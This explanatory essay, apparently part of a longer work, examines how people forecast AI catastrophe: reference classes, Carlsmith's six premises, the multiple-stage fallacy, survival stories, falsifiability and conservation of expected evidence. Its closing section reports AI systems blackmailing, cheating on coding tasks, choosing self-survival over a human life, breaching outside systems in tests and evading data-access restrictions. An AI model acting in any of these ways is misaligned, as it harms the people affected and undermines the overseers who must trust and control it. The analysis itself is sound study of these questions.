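People who debate AI online use the term "reference class tennis" for an exchange in which each side answers the other's reference class with a different one. Neither side can win, because there is no agreed record of which class tends to be right. *Inside/Outside View*, a wiki page, describes two people forecasting the effects of the Internet, one by comparing it to agriculture and the other by comparing it to television. Both claim to be taking the outside view, and they can only end the argument by abandoning it.

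Wesley, another concerned participant, thought that if different classes imply different priors, people should at least doubt extremely confident starting points. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to a class that implies a 0.1% risk and 10% weight to one that implies a 50% risk. The weighted average is about 5%. To stay under 1%, the forecaster must give the second class less than 2% weight, which is a strong opinion on an unsettled question.

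### Kokotajlo's case for dropping the term

Some of these arguments run longer because people use "outside view" to mean different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had once urged people to use the outside view far more than came naturally, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he recommends giving up the phrase. Looking back on hundreds of conversations, he listed what people had called an outside view. The list includes computing a base rate, extending a trend, averaging several methods, going along with majority opinion, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class.

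Kokotajlo's main worry is that people will trust the looser methods because of the good reputation of the strict one, which uses base rates. There is evidence that base rates improve forecasts, but someone who shifts an estimate by gut feeling to correct for a suspected bias has not used one, and neither has someone who finds doom too weird to believe. Kokotajlo also quotes a claim that people have to use the outside view to understand AI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there were past takeoffs to count.

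Kokotajlo would keep all the methods and name each one. A reviewer on the same website replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that some misuse doesn't make a concept useless. Another reader kept both terms for a broad contrast between looking for patterns and looking at mechanisms. That contrast is real and roughly matches the one between Blake and LeCun. But Kokotajlo's advice still helps with reading forecasts, because a person who reports 0.1% "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may only mean that extinction sounds far-fetched.

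Kokotajlo also accepted a correction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky pointed out that a proper reference class needs many cases that closely resemble the one being forecast, and that anything looser is an analogy. By that standard, the Industrial Revolution, the extinct mammals and most of the old technology scares are analogies.

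### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, on a blog they both wrote for. Their argument began with how AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve its own design, use the improved design to find further improvements, and go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or less. Hanson expected many firms and machines to share and trade their improvements, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

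Hanson based his forecast on a few great accelerations in history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. If another jump of similar size came, the economy would double within weeks. Reasoning from these past cases therefore led him to expect rapid change, with growth again spread across a whole economy.

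Yudkowsky objected that a handful of transitions is too small a sample, and that human brains of similar design had driven all the recent ones, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would change the mind doing the inventing. He thought the outside view works when the new case resembles the old ones as closely as this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. For something new, he recommended a "weak" inside view, which means reasoning about causes and expecting only rough conclusions, without dates or precise numbers.

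Hanson denied relying on analogy and said he was using abstractions, meaning general concepts from the study of growth and innovation that researchers had already checked against many familiar cases. He thought people should test a concept on familiar cases before applying it to unfamiliar ones, and that Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improvement had not been tested this way. Yudkowsky asked in reply where Hanson's abstractions came from and why they should still hold once their underlying causes had changed.

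By then they were arguing less about AI than about when to trust a general concept outside the cases that produced it. More facts about farming or steam engines wouldn't have helped settle that. Evidence about AI could still help with the original question, because people can observe whether one project pulls far ahead of the others. A commenter under Kokotajlo's post liked his argument partly because it confirmed a suspicion that calling Hanson's growth model an "outside view" made the reasoning behind it sound stronger than it was.

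### Five steps to doom or five steps to survival

The inside view has a problem too, because two people can divide the same future into steps and get opposite answers, as Teshi's "default-success" and "default-failure" illustrate. If each lists five steps with a 50% chance apiece, the one who multiplies the steps to extinction puts doom at about 3%, and the one who multiplies the steps to survival puts doom at about 97%. Nobody can accept both lists, because the chances of doom and survival would then add up to only about 6%.

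The conflict comes from an assumption that each list leaves out. The first forecaster assumes that humanity survives if any step in the chain fails, while the second assumes that humanity is doomed if any of the five requirements for survival fails. Neither assumption appears as a step, so neither gets a probability, and the two people can argue at length about individual steps without noticing these assumptions. Three of the skeptics in 2023 named the length of the chain to extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

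The two forecasters can find out where they differ by considering the same situation partway to a possible catastrophe and predicting what happens next. They might imagine that a company discovers its most capable system has been deceiving it, but keeps using the system because a competitor is close behind. If one thinks the danger has probably passed at that point and the other thinks most of it lies ahead, they disagree about the world.

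### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). All the events in the table would have to happen by 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at important tasks, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
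| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Building versions that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building flawed versions that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
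| All six | about 5% |

In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions, later asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probability of each of its premises. Their overall estimates were generally lower than Carlsmith's. The company also asked them separately for the probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Asking both ways is a useful check, because a person whose probabilities for the six premises multiply to 3% but who directly forecasts 0.3% must have been careless with one of the answers or must not trust the step-by-step argument.

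Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he praised the report as clear and well-reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%. But he condensed the argument into three claims, assigned them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and arrived at a risk of about 77%.

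Very little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from how soon they expect powerful AI. If we grant the first premise, that such AI becomes feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's remaining numbers imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply about 90%.

Some of Soares's reasons were about the world. He expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that they could fail to solve even a fairly easy alignment problem. He also thought that few AI systems would be both strong enough to do serious damage and weak enough for people to stop, so there might be no useful warning. But he objected to the form of the calculation too. He suspected that Carlsmith's long list of conditions had made the estimate too low, and he thought that survival, not catastrophe, required many things to go right.

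### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares's worry about long lists is also the subject of Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which criticises a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance of passing each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance of winning it. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

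Yudkowsky identified three errors behind forecasts like this one:

- People multiply the wrong probabilities. The chance of the fifth stage should be the chance in a world where the first four have already happened, and such a world may be very different from the one the forecaster has in mind.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so that some of the stages aren't really necessary.
- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If each of six stages really has a 90% chance, the product is 53%. If a cautious person writes down 70% for each, it falls to 12%.

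The first error is hard to avoid even for someone who knows about it. Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's list of about 30 things that would have to go right before doctors could revive a person frozen after death. A commenter who partly defended Yudkowsky's criticism pointed out that if the early steps went surprisingly well, the most likely reason would be that the freezing industry had become large and successful. Most of the later steps would then be more likely too, and nobody can adjust 30 probabilities for every such surprise.

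Other commenters disliked the label "fallacy". Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, and they complained that calling it a fallacy lets people dismiss any long list of stages without finding a mistake in it. One recalled that the best forecasters in Tetlock's project broke questions into stages "all the time". Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) presents the three errors as one way to "screw up predictive modeling", and several readers thought he had not made them in his own list.

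Silver's forecast is also only one case, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The comparison at the fourth stage is better evidence against his method, because it suggests he hadn't imagined how strong a candidate would have to be to get that far.

Carlsmith stated each of his probabilities on the assumption that the earlier premises hold, so he didn't make the first error in any simple way. He may still have adjusted too little, though it isn't obvious in which direction. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power, his 40% for the next step could be too low because oversight in that world is weak, or too high because its governments are now frightened.

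The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asks whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, whereas Lifland would ask whether it will reach a state in which a catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. A world that has narrowly avoided catastrophe by 2070, with dangerous systems still in use, counts as a success on Carlsmith's question but not on Lifland's. Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's question leads people to underestimate the risk.

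*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the contrast formally. Carlsmith treated catastrophe as the intersection of six conditions, all of which must hold. In a 2022 essay, Soares treated it as the union of several, any one of which is enough. He argued that a good outcome requires a solution to the technical problem, a well-run organisation to apply it, and a world that allows it to do so.

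*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, which is just as easy to make: listing several sufficient causes can push a probability too high. Suppose there are five independent ways for AI to destroy humanity, each with a true probability of 5%. The chance that at least one happens is 23%. If a forecaster reluctant to write down small numbers gives each 15%, the total rises to 56%. Someone who rejects Carlsmith's 5% because he multiplied six middling numbers should be equally suspicious of a high estimate built from five such numbers.

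So neither arrangement is neutral, and neither is a fallacy in itself. Whether catastrophe has many necessary conditions or many sufficient ones depends on how AI, companies and governments behave. For example, an AI might find a dozen ways to attack, but if they all need physical equipment that people control, one defence could block them all.

### Survival stories

A third way of dividing up the future starts from survival but multiplies the chances of failure. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could come through the development of AI, and find four main ways:

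- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

They treat these as layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. At 10% per layer the figure is 66%, and at 90% per layer it is one in 10,000. The last two estimates of doom differ by a factor of 6,561, although the forecasters' numbers for each layer differ by a factor of only nine. (The paper attaches the 6,561 to the chances of survival, which actually differ by a factor of about three.)

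Most of the paper is about why each layer might fail. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, which makes a scientific dead end less likely. A ban would have to bind every country, although each has an interest in defecting. AI and humans may compete for resources, and AI may resent our attempts to control it. Oversight would have to become more reliable as AI became more powerful, and there are limits to how reliable people can make it. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to keep the probability of destruction under 5%. To get it down to 5%, someone who is 80% sure that a scientific barrier or a ban will hold needs to be 75% sure that one of the other two layers would work if those failed.

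They say that the method shifts the burden of proof, because skeptics must now explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticizing stories of destruction. This helps get skeptics to state their assumptions. But forecasters have no burden to shift, since giving a probability of doom also gives a probability of survival. Skeptics can also reply that people often escape dangers in ways nobody described in advance.

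The skeptics also use this arithmetic. One working layer is enough to save everyone, so each extra layer lowers the estimated risk. Cappelen and colleagues allow for a fifth category of unlisted stories but doubt that it would justify strong optimism. If this fifth layer also had a 50% chance of working, it would halve the moderate estimate to about 3%. To lower that estimate to the 2023 skeptics' 0.12%, the unlisted stories would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

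The two figures aren't directly comparable. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, and they count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. Many skeptics expect powerful AI to become dominant only long after 2100, so they could consistently accept a substantial figure for that longer period and broader definition.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

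A forecaster who has worked through a six-step argument still has to decide how far to act on it when other considerations count against it. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays on AI risk the skeptics read in 2023, addressed this in a 2014 blog post, *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking*. Sequence thinking means building a single model of the problem, making a best guess at each part, and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means weighing the implications of several perspectives against one another, and giving limited weight to an uncertain perspective however dramatic its conclusion.

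Changing one step can move a sequence thinker's forecast much more than a cluster thinker's. If Carlsmith had given his third premise 80% instead of 40%, his answer would have doubled to about 10%, and a sequence thinker would have doubled their forecast too. A cluster thinker might also rely on a base rate, a survey of experts and a general suspicion of long arguments. None of these depends on the third premise, so their forecast would change much less.

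Karnofsky thought cluster thinking was better for reaching decisions. One bad number or missing consideration can make a long argument go badly wrong, and the person making it usually can't tell where the error is. Perspectives that have little in common are less likely to fail for the same reason. When a single line of reasoning reaches a conclusion that every other consideration counts against, a hidden mistake is often the best explanation.

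Karnofsky also saw great value in sequence thinking, especially for discussion and for finding new ideas. When someone writes down six premises and a number for each, critics can see exactly which ones they dispute. Cluster thinkers base much of their reasoning on weights they can't fully explain, and they can keep their conclusion despite almost any argument by giving that argument a little less weight. The case for sequence thinking is strongest for unprecedented dangers. If AI were about to destroy humanity, base rates and common sense would probably still be reassuring, and a theoretical argument might be the only warning.

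Cluster thinking doesn't automatically favour the skeptics, because the result depends heavily on how the forecaster combines the perspectives. The forecaster who gave 90% weight to a risk of 0.1% and 10% weight to a risk of 50% got about 5% by averaging the probabilities. Taking the geometric mean of the odds with the same weights gives about 0.2%. One alarming perspective can dominate an average of probabilities, while a very reassuring one can pull the geometric mean of the odds far down. Two cluster thinkers who agree on every perspective and weight could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 25.

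### Which of these disputes better estimates could settle

Carlsmith and Soares disagree mostly about facts. Both accept estimating the risk from premises, and research on how hard alignment is, or on how governments respond to AI accidents, would bear on the premises they disagree about most. The choice between default-success and default-failure is also largely a factual question, since people can study whether particular safeguards would stop particular kinds of attack.

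The dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy is about method, but both sides could accept the same test. Researchers could have some forecasters answer questions directly and others answer the same questions stage by stage, then compare their accuracy once the outcomes are known. They could also vary the number of stages to see whether longer lists lower estimates, as Yudkowsky expects. The questions would be short-term, so people could still dispute how far the results apply to extinction.

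Better estimates would help least in deciding which reference class to use and how much weight to give a detailed argument when the analogies suggest a different conclusion. Facts can rule out a bad analogy, but if several loose ones remained, forecasters would still have to decide how much each one counts. Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on that in 2008, and neither could the two camps in 2023. Some people conclude that nobody should put a number on the risk, and others that no argument should change our minds much until someone has demonstrated the danger.

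## Whether theory counts before anything has been demonstrated

Some people won't give AI catastrophe a large probability until researchers have seen AI systems do something that makes it plausible. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* called this a conservative epistemology, meaning doubt that abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data. The commenter thought attitudes to this epistemology might be the main source of disagreement about AI risk among machine learning researchers.

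Others hold that a sound theory can justify forecasting a high probability of catastrophe before anything has gone wrong, and that waiting may be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, engineers can test their ideas for controlling AI before it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. After that, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so the ideas have to work the first time, and the danger can't be fully demonstrated without the catastrophe happening.

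Theory has sometimes earned trust before a demonstration. The United States never test-fired the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, because physicists were confident it would work. But they had spent years measuring how uranium behaves, so they had already tested the parts of the theory. Much of the argument about AI is over whether theories of what goals an AI will have rest on comparable evidence.

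### The case from Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Someone seeing gunpowder for the first time could not work out by reasoning alone that it explodes. An entrant in a 2023 essay competition run by Open Philanthropy applied this to AI. The entrant argued that the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would destroy humanity is about cause and effect, so it is more like the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow than like a theorem about triangles. The entrant concluded that only experience of AI systems could support the claim, and that thinking about the argument for years adds little.

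Hume also advised people making decisions not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because some event is sure to upset the reasoning. The entrant thought history supports this advice, since no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor.

The same essay draws a factual conclusion from Hume. If knowledge depends on observation, a superintelligent AI couldn't devise a devastating weapon by reasoning alone. It would need data and experiments, which take time. So an argument about how people should reason about AI also leads to a claim about what AI could do, and that claim could be wrong even if Hume was right about human knowledge.

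The essay gives less support to very low forecasts than it may seem to. Its author wanted people to widen their error bars, and a forecaster at 0.1% who does that will usually raise the estimate, because there is hardly any room to lower it. Also, neither side has direct experience to draw on, since nobody has watched a superhuman AI destroy a civilisation or leave one alone. A Humean who is confident that AI is safe must be relying on experience of something else, such as earlier technologies, and has to explain why AI resembles it.

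### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more specific complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, aimed at Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. The book's central claim is that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop preferences alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

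Barnett and colleagues want a theory of training that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these facts all along. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

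Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, since its developers trained it to act friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison everyone. They argue that such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

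The comparison helps them less than they suggest. We have long experience with coworkers, and very few are poisoners. If an employer had repeatedly altered this coworker's brain until he brought cookies, the cookies would tell us much less about his character. That still wouldn't make poison likely. Yudkowsky and Soares can get from "we can't tell" to "it will probably kill us" only if their theory is right.

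Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also think the evidence contradicts it. These complaints are compatible only if they apply to different readings of the theory. On its natural reading, the theory predicted hostile behaviour that hasn't appeared, while on a reading that fits the evidence, it predicts nothing before the catastrophe itself.

Barnett and colleagues also attack the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think upbringing is the better comparison, because a child raised where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will almost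 certainly come to think so too. This is also a theoretical argument about systems that nobody has built yet, so people who expect doom aren't the only ones who use such arguments.

### Whether safety is any easier to falsify

Some replies to the essay were about what should count as evidence. One reader objected to Barnett and colleagues' insistence on empirical evidence. Another, S.K., answered them line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. S.K. conceded that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor is an unfortunate quirk, but thought it makes people less receptive to the arguments without affecting whether they apply to reality.

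A better reply, which defenders of the case for doom have made for years, is that predictions of safety are equally hard to falsify. Someone who expected AI to become general and able to act on its own risked being wrong where people who thought such AI was a century away would have been right. But a skeptic who expected the same systems and thinks they will be harmless may make the same predictions as that person about everything before a catastrophe, so the skeptic's view is no easier to test. A forecast that everything will be fine is compatible with every AI incident so far, because each one was small enough to survive.

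This reply is sound when two people expect the same things to happen in the meantime, but it doesn't excuse a theory that would fit any outcome. If one person predicts that the sky on some planet is green and another predicts that it isn't, either could be wrong. A third person who predicts that it may or may not be green can't be wrong, whichever of the other two they are arguing with.

Barnett and colleagues hold that the most plausible dangers have direct precedents in existing systems, and that developers can keep fixing problems as they appear. A serious failure with no precedent would count against this view, and so would a known failure that developers repeatedly tried and failed to fix over several generations of models.

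It is harder to say what would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, because they think it practically impossible to predict what a mature AI will want, and so they can't be expected to predict much about its behaviour. They can still be confident of the outcome if nearly every possible set of preferences is fatal to humans, but then the whole forecast depends on that claim, and observations of current systems are only loosely relevant to it.

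A claim that nobody can check in practice may still be true, but the difficulty of checking it matters more as confidence rises. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% can say that the argument seems plausible and nobody has ruled it out. An estimate of 95% requires a positive reason to dismiss nearly every way the argument could fail, and successful predictions would be the most natural source of one.

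### Ngo and Yudkowsky on deep theories

Yudkowsky had faced a friendlier version of this demand in September 2021, in a long online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also took the danger seriously but was less pessimistic. They were discussing expected utility theory, in which an agent gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thought that any system good at solving many new problems would have roughly this structure inside it, whether or not it reasoned in those terms, and that highly capable systems of this kind would be very dangerous.

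Ngo asked which successful predictions the theory had made. He said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that falsifiable predictions are about the only reliable protection against this. He argued that if a theory supports such strong claims about future machines, we should have learned something new from it about the agents we can already observe.

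Yudkowsky thought new predictions were the wrong test for such a simple theory. He said the theory does make predictions, but people already know them from common sense. For example, if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which specifically predicts that people enjoy sex. That prediction impresses nobody because everybody already knew it, even though organisms could have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. He also pointed out that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general problem-solving. Ngo thought that having only two examples made the lack of new predictions about them more serious.

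Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who still tries to work out which way is north and walks that way, but with less confidence than a map would justify. He said that if the question had been about thermodynamics, he would simply have announced that a perpetual motion machine can't work. Soares, who was moderating, suspected that the two men had a meta-level disagreement about which conclusions people may draw from which observations.

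The forest comparison answers the charge that nobody may forecast without a tested theory, but it doesn't show how confident a forecaster without one can be. Yudkowsky expressed a lot of confidence for someone without a tested theory. Earlier in the same conversation, he had put the chance that some unexpected development would save humanity at less than 10%, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

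The most useful part of the exchange was about a forecast that could already be compared with events. In 2008 Yudkowsky had concentrated on AI that improves its own design, but deep learning then produced powerful systems mainly through larger networks and more computing power. Yudkowsky said his argument about self-improvement had been correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that making a forecast also means assuming that nothing else will make its subject irrelevant, so a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect forecast. Yudkowsky agreed. A true theory can therefore still mislead people about the future, and they won't discover this by checking its logic.

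After the conversation appeared online, a reader tried to supply what Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another and back again, but doing so uses energy. Utility theory implies that they should shut down one of the two pathways, depending on which nutrient is scarce. If biologists found bacteria running both at once, the reader expected them to discover some hidden benefit, and said that finding none would count heavily against the theory. Such a test could show that the theory describes bacteria well, but not whether training produces AI that fits the theory well enough to be dangerous.

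Ngo and Yudkowsky did agree that successful predictions matter. In another of their sessions, Yudkowsky called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, some evidence for Dario Amodei's views, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about it. They disagreed about what to conclude when a theory has no such success.

### What today's forecast owes to tomorrow's evidence

People who want a demonstration first usually say that they would change their minds if they saw one. That commits them to something now. If D stands for the demonstration, probability theory requires that

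P(doom) = P(D) × P(doom if D) + P(no D) × P(doom if no D).

This is the earlier rule that a current forecast must equal the average of the expected later ones, known as conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% after a demonstration, much as the median skeptic in the 2023 study would. If the demonstration has a 1% chance, it contributes only 0.01 percentage points to today's forecast. The two forecasts are then consistent as long as the skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe without a demonstration at about 0.09%. But if the demonstration has a 50% chance, it contributes 0.5 points by itself, so today's forecast must be at least 0.5%.

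| Chance of the demonstration | Lowest consistent forecast today, if it would raise doom to 1% | If it would raise doom to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% |

A skeptic can therefore keep a low probability of catastrophe if they think a demonstration is unlikely or would be weak evidence. But a skeptic who expects a demonstration and says it would alarm them can't consistently stay at 0.1% until it arrives.

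In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith derives the rule that a forecaster should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will later be x times as high. He applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. To be consistent, Thorstad would have to give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise his estimate above 0.2%. Carlsmith also considers people who want to see a paper in *Nature* before they worry. If they think such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing in the next few years, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

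Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. The 5% estimate in his report implied that, if he were faced with the relevant kind of AI, he would on average be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He blames his gut feelings, because distant events feel unreal to him even when he predicts them. In one of his examples, a forecaster thinks it 80% likely that a future model will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% after meeting such a model and at 10% otherwise. The forecast should be 42% now. If the forecaster wrongly guesses that meeting the model would raise the probability only to 20%, the forecast will be 18%. It will then jump to 50% when the model arrives, even though the forecaster expected the model.

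One objection is that people may become less rational when they see an impressive machine. A nervous flyer, for example, knows that the plane will seem more dangerous after boarding, but shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk beforehand. Carlsmith accepts the example but generally trusts his future self more, because his future self will have more data. The formula covers only changes of mind that the evidence justifies, so a skeptic who expects to panic for no good reason can leave the panic out.

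Conservation of expected evidence requires the changes a person expects in their belief to average out to zero, but it allows one direction to be more likely than the other. People often think it rules this out. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can expect tomorrow's newspaper to make them slightly surer, which is balanced by a 1% chance that it will make them far less sure. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell them. Most likely they will see no sign, and their risk will rise to 10%. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive and probably to be safe can likewise expect to grow more worried for a while, but only a little. Jumping to 50% because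 powerful AI arrived on schedule would mean that the earlier forecast was wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Carlsmith recalls someone worried about AI saying in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. Conservation of expected evidence rules that out. Lawfare notes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has remained stable since 2022, although AI has changed a great deal. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a forecast of 99% has almost no room to rise. A finding ten times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one would raise it only to 99.9%. But an equally strong reassuring finding should lower it to about 91%, so a forecaster who stays at 99% for years is implying that no such finding has appeared.

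How much a lack of warning signs should lower a forecast of catastrophe depends on how likely those signs were to appear if the danger were real. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of sending weapons to Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance that Putin will use a nuclear bomb, and on the other it carries none. If the two theories start out equally likely, three deliveries without a bomb lower the probability of the first only from 50% to 48.5%. Three uneventful releases of new AI models would be equally weak evidence of safety if the danger from each were that small.

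This helps explain when waiting is reasonable. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 5% chance, and thinks a clear warning would appear in half of the cases where catastrophe is coming and in a tenth of the cases where it isn't. A warning would raise the forecast to about 21%. If the time for warnings passed without one, the forecast would fall only to 2.8%, which is still far too high to ignore. But if warnings precede 95% of catastrophes, the absence of one lowers the forecast to 0.3%, and the person has a good case for relaxing.

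Much of the dispute over demonstrations therefore depends on whether people would see the danger in time, which is a question about AI. Barnett and colleagues think they would. They describe a long continuum between powerless systems and ones that could take over the world, and place Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer anyone. They expect people to notice and correct problems as AI passes through that range. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. The story illustrates the fear but gives no reason to share it. Barnett and colleagues' argument also has a gap, since a system in the middle of the range might behave well because it isn't yet strong enough to gain from behaving badly.

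### How people read the recent incidents

The two sides interpret the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour from AI systems in or before 2025, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on programming tasks, and several models choosing in a hypothetical scenario to let a person die to ensure their own survival. They think these cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues review the same list and find the behaviour distinctly human, since people also blackmail and cheat. They add that such behaviour is rare in AI systems.

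Readers of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* disagreed about the list. One called it fairly weak but meaningful evidence and thought some of the behaviour was somewhat alien. Another agreed that the behaviour was alien, in the sense of being far from what a random person would do, but considered it practically negligible as evidence about human extinction. These two agreed on the facts and how to describe them, and disagreed only about how strongly they counted as evidence of doom. A third thought alienness was a distraction, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be very dangerous.

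Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, and reported having eliminated the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This fits Barnett and colleagues' view well, because the behaviour came from human writing and the developers repaired it. But people who fear that training produces motives nobody chose can point out that the developers hadn't intended to teach the behaviour and worked out its source only after it had appeared.

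More serious incidents followed in 2026. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that some of Anthropic's most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios focused mainly on how companies secure their tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued more strongly for an innocent explanation, stressing that the models had been told they were in a simulation and that none had decided to break out.

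If that reading is right, a model that knew the systems were real would have held back. Anthropic tested something close to this by altering a transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, in some cases tried to stop, and never hid evidence or coordinated with other copies. So the mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, but the models also didn't show the independent aims that theories of takeover describe.

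Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by American government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have and got around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was significantly less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents.

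The standard that moved the median skeptic in 2023 was an evaluator's finding of dangerous autonomous abilities, and neither set of incidents meets it. A skeptic can therefore leave a forecast of 0.1% nearly unchanged without breaking any promise. Someone who expects catastrophe can reply that AI systems would disregard restrictions before a catastrophe, but they would also do so often if developers were gradually fixing such faults.

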